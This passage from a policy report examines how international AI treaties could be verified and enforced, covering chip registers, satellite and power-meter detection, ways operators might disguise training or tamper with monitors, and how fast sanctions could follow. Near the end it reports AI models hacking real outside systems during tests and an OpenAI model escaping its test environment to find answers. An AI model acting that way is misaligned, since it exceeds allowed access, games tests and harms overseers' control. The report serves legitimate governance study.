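Other proposed rules concern safety. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a duty to test how much a new model would help people obtain weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any serious risk before releasing the model widely. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on the research itself.

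The evidence for these breaches would differ a great deal in how many governments could examine it:

| Breach | Main evidence | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Large undeclared data centre | Satellite images, then a visit | The images: any government. The contents: only visitors |
| Small undeclared data centre | Informers, intelligence, electricity records | Governments with their own sources |
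| Missing chips | A register and a count on site | Inspectors, and others if they can see the register |
| Forbidden training at a declared site | Power readings, re-running of declared work | Inspectors and the laboratories they trust |
| Skipped safety test | No test report for a released model | Anyone, if the treaty makes reports public |
| Falsified safety test | A repeat of the test on the same model | Inspectors with access to the model |

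### Undeclared data centres

Chips turn electricity into heat, so analysts look for cooling equipment. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The data centre could fit in a 2,000-square-metre building, where such equipment would look odd. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an American survey in which only 3 per cent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres had a cooling tower. With 1,000 chips, the operator can use air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

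Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 MW. They acknowledge that this figure comes from a single public analysis, in which a program sorted satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all the smaller ones, though there were only four. Intelligence agencies may do better.

Finding a data centre is harder than recognising one in a photograph. Epoch AI, a research group, searched building permits, company documents and satellite images, and located sites holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It searched only for very large sites, so a wider search would find more. Epoch AI also traced 15.7 million of the chips, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigating the other 4.5 million more closely would still leave around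 a million unaccounted for.

How much these gaps matter depends on where a treaty sets its limit. Suppose each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its maximum. A hidden data centre would then reach the proposed limits in the following times:

| Hidden chips | Power | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
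| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |

Satellites are well suited to enforcing a limit of 10²⁷, because a secret site would have to be several times larger than 10 MW to reach it within a few years. But 1,000 chips in an ordinary-looking building could pass a limit of 10²⁴ in a month, so satellites are a poor way to enforce that one. Better training methods also reduce the computing power that a dangerous model needs, so a treaty would probably have to lower its limits over time. All of this assumes that the operator isn't trying to hide the site, and Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

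For the largest sites, commercial satellite images would make the evidence almost publicly verifiable. But while a photograph of the Krasnoyarsk radar showed the breach itself, a photograph of a data centre shows only a building with heavy cooling, and the owner can say that it mines cryptocurrency. The US government has counted 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone, some drawing hundreds of megawatts.

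Inspectors could settle whether a breach occurred if the host let them in. If it refused, other governments could treat the refusal itself as a breach. Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty can define non-cooperation as a violation. Everyone would see the refusal, as they saw North Korea's in 1993, even if the suspected breach remained unproven.

### Missing chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favour tracking chips over searching for buildings. Developers can increasingly train one model across several small data centres, so a search for large sites alone might miss a violation. Chips are also easier to track from manufacture because few companies can make them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, produces almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the special memory they need, and one Dutch company,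 ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits.

An authority could register each chip as it leaves the factory and follow it to a declared data centre, where inspectors would check serial numbers against the register. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such inspections as possible now, although they take a lot of labour and cannot be continuous.

Future chips might also report their location. A chip would answer signals from several servers at known places, and the delay of each reply would set a maximum distance between the chip and that server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,000 kilometres from the server. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret digital key. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the location.

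A register would give outsiders good evidence only if they could see it and trusted whoever kept it. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home, which may be the hardest part. A failed count would show that chips are missing, but not where they went, or whether the government took them, a company sold them or somebody stole them. As with the chemical attacks in Syria, it would be easier to prove that a breach occurred than to prove who was responsible.

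### How one diversion came to light

Smuggling cases give some idea of how well chip counts work in practice. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These are national rules, not a treaty. China never promised to refuse the chips, and the United States can change the rules alone, as it did in January 2026 when it began to allow conditional sales of the H200, one of the restricted chips.

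In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to Supermicro, a California company that builds AI servers. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and the accused arranged to send many of them on to China in unmarked boxes. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025. If each chip cost $40,000, including its share of the server, that would be about 13,000 chips, enough to fill a data centre slightly larger than the smallest that satellites can reliably detect.

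The manufacturer's own checks failed. Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) reports that compliance staff put shipments on hold and ordered audits, but the accused worked to lift the holds and arranged for a "friendly" auditor. In an August 2025 audit, the auditor stayed away from the warehouse and accepted photos and videos of non-working replicas, according to TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War*.

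The American export control agency later told Supermicro that the buyer was diverting its orders to China. The accused allegedly staged replicas again for an official inspection in December, but this time the agency stopped further shipments to the buyer. Surveillance cameras had recorded two men preparing the replicas. The Justice Department did not explain in its announcement how the agency first learned of the diversion.

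The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that one of the three, a broker named Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that Supermicro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, pleaded not guilty and that the third remained a fugitive. Much of the account is therefore still an allegation.

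If the prosecutors are right, billions of dollars' worth of servers passed through the scheme before anyone stopped it, even though the seller was legally required to know its customer. Counting boxes was not enough, so treaty inspectors would need to switch machines on and read the chips' identities themselves. They would probably still depend on tips about where to look.

The case also shows that proof against a company falls far short of proof against a state. Any government can read the charges and see the camera images. But Tom's Hardware reports that the servers went to the Chinese company Alibaba, which denies receiving them, and foreign governments can't check whether it did. Even convictions would establish only what the sellers did. A treaty body would also have to decide whether the receiving government knew about the shipments, and it might treat a government that investigated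 promptly the way other states treated China over CFC-11.

### Forbidden training at a declared site

A data centre may have permission to run finished models for customers but not to train new ones. Inspectors know where its chips are and need to find out what the chips are doing.

A data centre's electricity use can suggest that it is training AI. During training, thousands of chips calculate at full power and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter on a data centre's main supply. From five minutes of readings, their method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. The most effective disguise they found hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute readings.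 From a full day of readings, the method still detected at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs, with a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. In small-scale tests, disguised training also needed roughly two to four times as much computing power.

The meters would probably catch a hidden training run, but an alarm would be weak proof of one. Suppose one site in 1,000 is hiding a run on a given day. Among 1,000 sites, the meters would produce on average 0.87 correct alarms and one false alarm, so an alarm would be right only 47 per cent of the time. The meters also detect training by its rhythm, and other kinds of work can produce a similar one. An alarm would therefore justify an inspection but not a sanction. Nobody has yet tried the method on a real data centre.

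Sensors closer to the chips pick up more. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe around an Nvidia chip's power cable, recorded the current during permitted work, and had a program flag anything different. The program caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds. It gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips, each with its own probe, would have about 27,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would need a way to combine the readings. The experiment used only one chip and a very small model.

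Kimpson found a more worrying weakness in the recordings of permitted work. If the operator tampered with them, the monitor could miss hidden training while appearing to work normally. Other governments would therefore have to trust both the sensors and the inspectors' setup of the system.

Inspectors can also check the operator's records by repeating some of the work:

1. The operator keeps a log of everything the chips do.
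2. It commits itself to the log by handing over a "hash" of each entry, a short code computed from the data. Changing the data changes the code, and nobody can work back from the code to the data.
3. Inspectors choose entries at random and re-run them in a separate data centre that both sides trust.
4. They compare the results with the log and check that the codes match.

If 1 per cent of the entries are false, 100 random checks have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one, and 300 checks have a 95 per cent chance. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes equipment that would hash and time-stamp all data entering and leaving a site, so that the operator could not alter the record later.

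A truthful log may still be incomplete, so inspectors would also check how many of the site's available chip-hours it covers, a method called compute accounting. At the speed assumed above, a training run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million chip-hours. A site with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a month, so inspectors can rule out a forbidden run in that month once they have accounted for a little over 90 per cent of them. To rule out a run spread over a year, they would have to account for more than 99 per cent of 876 million chip-hours. Inspectors therefore have to account for a greater share of chip-hours when the site is larger or the violation is slower.

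Most governments would not see the log or the power readings, so for them the case would be more like an IAEA finding on undeclared uranium than a seismic record of a nuclear test.

### Skipped and falsified safety tests

Whether outsiders could detect a skipped test depends mostly on how the treaty is written. If it required developers to publish a test report before releasing a model, anyone could see that a company had released a model without one. If it let developers send their reports to an inspectorate in confidence, only the inspectorate would know if one was missing. And if a government used a model secretly within its own armed forces, outsiders might not know the model existed.

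It is harder to prove that a developer falsified a test, for example by testing a safer model than the one it released. Scher and Thiergart suggest running both the test and the released model inside a protected area of the chip. This area would allow only software that both sides had approved, and it could confirm that the two models were identical. But they doubt that existing chips could withstand a determined government.

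Even when experts test the right model, they may disagree about the result. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) observe in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that arms control has relied on physical measurements that trained experts can confirm independently. No comparable measurement shows in advance that an AI system will cause harm. Laboratories that test the same soil for sarin should get the same answer, but they may get different answers from the same AI model if they question it in different ways. A government accused of falsifying a test could reply that it had used a different but reasonable method, and friendly governments could accept this without denying any of the facts.

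Evidence would therefore probably do least to unite other governments when a state is accused of breaking a safety duty. Simple duties, such as filing a report by a certain date, would be much easier to enforce than a duty to make a model safe.

### Proving compliance without revealing secrets

Inspections thorough enough to rule out a violation may also reveal things that the inspected state has good reason to hide. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off, and they use it to explain why arms control agreements are rare. Suppose Arda wants to confirm that Borland's data centres are not training a forbidden model. Borland can cheat if Arda's inspectors see too little, but if they see too much, Arda may learn how to copy Borland's best models or which buildings to attack in a war. When no level of access is both enough for Arda and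 safe for Borland, the two cannot agree, even if both would prefer to have the treaty.

AI makes the trade-off worse in one respect. A trained model is a computer file, so anyone who copies it has the whole model, whereas inspecting a missile does not give the inspector a missile.

Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) is more hopeful. Nearly all countries have agreed to disclose where their nuclear power plants are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Negotiators have also found instruments that let inspectors check one fact while revealing little else. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from a permitted one that looked the same from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors did this by measuring neutrons from the warheads,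 with little disruption to the missile force.

A power meter on a data centre's supply cable similarly records nothing about the model's contents. Re-running declared work reveals far more, so this has to happen somewhere both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart expect most of the technical methods to need years of development, and suggest that inspectors with more physical access could often make up for the missing technology. An agreement reached soon would therefore have to rely on the methods that expose the most secrets.

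Protecting secrets also tends to limit who can see the proof, as with intelligence that governments give the IAEA in confidence. Baker and colleagues would also keep whistleblowers' reports from the public.

Cryptography might weaken this link. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Borland could publish the hash of its training log with a proof that the log contains no run above 10²⁵ operations. Any government could check the proof on its own computers and learn nothing else about the model. A more limited version already exists for commercial customers. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents a system that lets a customer who pays to adapt a company's private model pick any stage of the work and have secure hardware repeat it, without the customer seeing the model.

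Even a perfect proof of this kind would cover only the log. It could not show that Borland had logged all its chips, including any stored in a warehouse. Governments would still depend on inspectors, registers and satellites for that, and would have to take some claims on trust.

Proofs of this kind would also make a failure to provide one unusually public. If the treaty required Borland to publish a valid proof every month and it missed a month, the lapse would be common knowledge at once. Borland might blame a software fault, and the missing proof would not show that it had trained a forbidden model. But nobody could dispute that it had missed the deadline, so the lapse could trigger a penalty agreed in advance.

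## Whether sanctions could follow a broken AI agreement in time

If other governments take a year to respond to a forbidden training run, the violator may already have the model it wanted. Drafts of AI agreements differ on who should respond and how, and some leave out penalties.

### What the drafts say about penalties

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, has published one of the most detailed procedures. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty against building AI much smarter than humans at all mental tasks. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. An Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would handle suspected breaches:

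1. Any member can raise a concern with the state it suspects, which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
2. If the explanation is not good enough, the accuser can ask for an inspection. The Council must approve it by consensus, and the host must then open the site within 24 hours.
3. If the Council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on data centres.

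The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the procedure is based, allows ten days for an explanation, according to *Article XI Dispute Resolution*, a commentary on the draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft allows five, which is fast for diplomats, but a violator could still finish a forbidden run before its explanation was due. At the speed assumed earlier for Nvidia's H100 chips, 10,000 hidden chips would pass 10²⁴ operations in about three days.

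A state can also take Protective Actions without waiting for the Council, if it has "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence or is about to. Except in emergencies, it should first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The Council reviews the action only afterwards. The attacking state must publish its purpose, its targets and its conditions for stopping, but it does not have to publish its evidence. The treaty's technical staff would pass everything they learned to the United States and China. Other members would probably see much less, and might have to judge an air strike by how much they trusted the country that carried it out.

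*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes the same limit of 10²⁴ operations but includes no penalties. Members would report suspected developers to the Security Council, settle disputes by consultation, and negotiate later over an agency to enforce the treaty.

Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, relies on each side's power to destroy the other's computers. The United States and China would pause the most dangerous AI research but keep building data centres. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, each country might build its new data centres abroad, where the rival could destroy them without killing anyone. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada. Each might also hold switches that shut down the other's chips. There would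 be no global regulator, but each country could check what the others were doing.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals but leave out penalties and the institutions that would impose them. They report that three include export controls on AI chips and two include controls on chip-making equipment. These controls are mainly meant to keep hardware from unmonitored users, but members could also use them to punish a violator.

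### Whether fear of conflict is enough

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) doubt that an agreement on superintelligence would need strong penalties. If the technology promised decisive military power, a state that raced to build it would risk an attack by its rivals. The state might also lose control of the system, or a few people might use it to take over the government. Once leaders understood these dangers, the prospect of conflict "may be enforcement enough".

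In one example, two states get 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p exceeds one-ninth, or about 11 per cent, so even poor monitoring could provide enough trust.

This conclusion depends on leaders believing that nobody wins a race. If the lone racer gets 12 instead of 2, racing is better whatever the other state does. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe how a government focused on its own survival might reason. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers both outcomes equally disastrous, it will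 race.

Some strategists expect rivals to sabotage any state that gets close to superintelligence, with or without a treaty. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks this argument into separate claims, including that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, and that China would then attack American AI projects to prevent this. Chinese leaders could believe the first claim and still hesitate to attack, because a government that fears war has reason to avoid bombing a data centre as well as provoking an attack on its own data centres.

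### Gan's model of a shrinking window

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind it. Both stop improving their AI systems but keep adding chips. If the follower secretly resumes work at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to overtake the leader. Overtaking takes longer than six months because much of the follower's earlier progress came from copying the leader, and it has less to copy as it catches up. A follower that waits before cheating has more chips and needs less time, so the leader has less time to respond even though the visible gap between the two countries stays the same.

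The payoffs are the same for both countries. Each gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that gets away with a secret advance gets 3.2, while the one that keeps waiting gets 0.6. If the cheating comes to light in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. The calculation then has three steps:

1. Being caught costs a cheat 2.2, the difference between 3.2 and 1.0. Cheating is no better than complying once the chance of being caught in time is about 32 per cent.
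2. If monitoring would produce m findings a month on average, the chance of at least one in a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). A 32 per cent chance requires mw to be at least 0.383.
3. Monitoring costs each country 27m, and complying is worth only 1.5 more than racing. Neither will pay for an m above 1.5/27, or 0.0556, so the window must be at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

In the example, computing power doubles every six months, and the window shrinks to 6.89 months by month 18.9. After that, the agreement is not valuable enough to justify deterring a secret advance.

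| Month of the pause | Window in months | Findings needed per month | Payoff after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. Halving the monitoring cost extends cooperation to month 31.8, and doubling it prevents an agreement from the start. Giving the follower as many chips as the leader also prevents an agreement, because the follower then catches up in 4.4 months. The minimum level of monitoring in the calculation makes cheating unattractive, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time.

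In the model, the rival responds to a violation by restarting its own AI development rather than imposing sanctions, and nobody can punish a country that has already broken out. Restarting is what Iklé calls restoration, and it deters cheating in the model only because both countries prefer the pause to a race.

The threat to restart must also be believable. It is in the main example, because racing has a payoff of 1.0 and waiting has a payoff of 0.6. Gan also tries much higher risks, with an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe if both countries race from the start of the pause. The leader would then rather keep waiting, so its threat isn't believable until safety research has made a race less dangerous, which takes 6.1 months. This is a problem for Katzke and Futerman's argument, because the more leaders fear a race, the less believable their threat to rejoin it becomes.

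Sanctions could punish a country that cheats without making the race more dangerous. Suppose we extend Gan's model so that a country caught in time also suffers sanctions worth 1. The chance of being caught then needs to be only 22 per cent, the minimum window falls to 4.4 months, and cooperation lasts until about month 30. If sanctions follow only half the time, cooperation lasts until about month 25. Giving other governments evidence they can check might therefore lengthen the pause by making sanctions more likely, even if monitors caught no more violations.

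### Past delays compared with the window

Findings in Gan's model are public and always true, so the two countries never argue about evidence. Time lost to argument would act like the model's delay between a finding and the response. A one-month delay moves the end of cooperation from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and a two-month delay moves it to month 10.9. If the response takes more than about five months, the window is too short to sustain cooperation even on the first day.

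The table below uses the delays in earlier disputes. The final column interpolates between Gan's published values.

| Past response | Delay | Cooperation would last until about |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions after North Korea's first nuclear test | 5 days | Month 18 |
| Expulsions of Russian diplomats over Salisbury | 22 days | Month 16 |
| Sanctions after North Korea's six tests, on average | 32 days | Month 15 |
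| Return of UN sanctions on Iran after the 2025 finding | 107 days | Month 5 |
| UN sanctions on Iran after the disclosure of Fordow | 257 days | Never |

The comparison makes sanctions look faster than they are. The delay in the model ends when the other country has resumed its programme, whereas a sanctions vote only starts the economic pressure. However, governments might act faster against a threat they thought was months away than they did against Iran, whose programme took many years.

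A ban on new chips would also leave the violator with the chips it already had. Gan estimates that halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its 12-month catch-up time by only 1.3 months, and that cutting the speed of its own research by a quarter adds 1.5 months. An embargo could therefore slow a long project but would do little against one that was nearly finished.

The window could also be far shorter than Gan assumes. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* considers what would happen if Plan A broke down after years of building data centres. Using the AI Futures Project's own estimates, it calculates that computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033, so AI systems could improve one another about 25 times faster than without the pause and make a year's progress in about two weeks. By 2040 the same progress might take less than a day, and no government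 could negotiate sanctions in that time.

### Penalties agreed in advance

Governments can save time by agreeing on the penalty before anyone breaks the rules, so that they don't have to bargain over its severity during the crisis. The snapback procedure for Iran went further, because sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to stop them. In Gan's example, each month saved would let the pause last about four months longer.

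An automatic penalty still needs a trigger, and governments can argue about whether the trigger has occurred. Russia and China, for example, still deny that the snapback was valid. With an imprecise trigger, members would also punish innocent states. In the earlier example of power meters, more than half of the alarms were false, so most automatic embargoes would be mistaken. A refused inspection or a missed monthly report would be a better trigger. The penalty could be a temporary halt to chip deliveries, which members could lift when the state complied.

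Negotiators could also make each side's chips depend on the other side's active consent. Three of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include licences in a chip's built-in software that let the chip run only while it has permission. In Plan A, American chips would need regular encrypted messages from China, and Chinese chips would need them from the United States. If the messages stopped, the chips would stop too, including those already installed. Withholding the messages would work much faster than a trade ban, but it would fail if the violator had secretly disabled the mechanism.

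Larger penalties are harder to make believable. Under Plan A, if the United States cheated and China destroyed the new American data centres, China would expect to lose its own in return. Forethought points out that this is the reverse of nuclear deterrence, where the fear of retaliation is supposed to stop the first strike. The exchange would also leave China further behind, because its computing power would fall from more than half of the United States' to a tenth once both sides had only their older computers. To stop the violator from quickly rebuilding, both sides might also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of their economies.

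Forethought suggests that reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres without human approval after a violation. This would remove hesitation, but a false alarm could then destroy much of two economies before anyone checked the evidence. A government that discovered a violation might also hide it to avoid the consequences, as American officials had reason to do under the automatic nuclear sanctions laws of the 1970s.

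### A small coalition of chip suppliers

An embargo on advanced chips would need very few governments, because the handful of companies that dominate the supply chain are based in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that this supply chain would be fairly easy to monitor and hard to copy in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten also think that nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips.

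The sanctioning game described earlier fails if one of five governments stays out, but a chip embargo might need only one supplier to stop selling, because a missing part stops production. Taiwan could cut off new processors within months, while a Dutch ban on exporting new chipmaking machines would mainly affect factories that were not yet running. No supplier would have to fear that acting alone would be useless, but each might wait for another to bear the cost.

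Suppose the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea each gain 5 if at least one of them stops deliveries to the violator, and each country that does so loses 2 in trade. If the four choose separately, there is an equilibrium in which each does nothing 74 per cent of the time, because acting and waiting are then equally attractive. In 29 per cent of cases nobody acts, even though all four have seen the proof and would gain if deliveries stopped. They could avoid this by agreeing in advance which country must stop deliveries first and how the others will compensate it.

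Companies hurt by export controls would also resist an embargo, which would hurt them again. Forethought says that Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to lift export controls on its chips. The United States has restricted sales of its best chips to China since 2022, so an agreement might have to restore some of that trade before anyone could threaten to cut it off.

### When the violator is a great power

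An embargo would work best against a country that makes no advanced chips of its own. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says that all the important companies and factories are in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". Washington and Beijing could therefore control chip supplies to almost everyone else, but they would have much more trouble enforcing the rules against each other.

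If China broke the agreement, the other suppliers could cut it off, but it has its own chipmakers, including Huawei and SMIC. If the United States did, Taiwan and South Korea would have to embargo the country that helps protect them, which is hard to imagine. China may therefore see an agreement enforced only by chip embargoes as one-sided. Plan A's foreign data centres and shutdown switches would at least give both powers a way to hurt each other.

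The United States and China can both veto Security Council sanctions, so Miotti's plan to report suspected violators to the Council would not work against either of them or, probably, a close ally. The Executive Council in Scher and colleagues' draft must approve inspections by consensus, so either country could also block an inspection on its own territory, unless accused members were excluded from the decision. The consensus rule might thus prevent a joint inspection that could convince other countries, and the accuser could still act alone, with anything from trade restrictions to an air strike, on evidence those countries had not seen.

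American critics also doubt that China would accept penalties. NIPP (2026), a think tank, argues that China has benefited from trade agreements while using its power to stop others from enforcing them. Other great powers have avoided enforcement too. Russia vetoed penalties on its ally Syria, and the United States left the Iran deal while Iran was complying. An agreement between the United States and China would probably depend less on the Security Council than on whether each side could quickly withdraw something the other valued.

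### Safety duties and company disclosures

When a company breaks a safety rule, it often holds most of the evidence. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September 2026 in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, the company said that the instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. It judged that the models had acted recklessly and had discounted signs that the systems were real.

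Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents, according to CNN and The Indian Express. The 80,000 Hours interview also discusses an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked another company while looking for the answers to a test.

On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. The report came 127 days after Anthropic's first disclosure. The Commission would act under the EU's AI Act, which is ordinary law, not a treaty. Since August the Commission has been able to examine general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

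The Commission had advantages that the Security Council lacked when dealing with Iran and Syria. The companies had admitted the main facts, no foreign government could veto an investigation, and both companies wanted access to the European market. It still took the Commission months to start planning a case, possibly because the admissions did not settle whether anyone had broken the law. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that an exemption for research covers this kind of testing. Iran similarly acknowledged the Fordow plant but denied that it had been required to declare it earlier.

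A company that expects a fine after every honest report has a reason to report less, and outsiders may never learn of an incident that appears only in its own records. A treaty could reduce this problem by requiring reports within a fixed time and punishing concealment more heavily than the incident. Inspectors would still need access to company records to find out what the reports left out.

The European case also doesn't test whether states would punish one another, because the Commission reportedly plans to investigate companies, not governments. If the same incidents had broken a treaty, its members would have had to decide whether the United States was responsible for what its companies had done.
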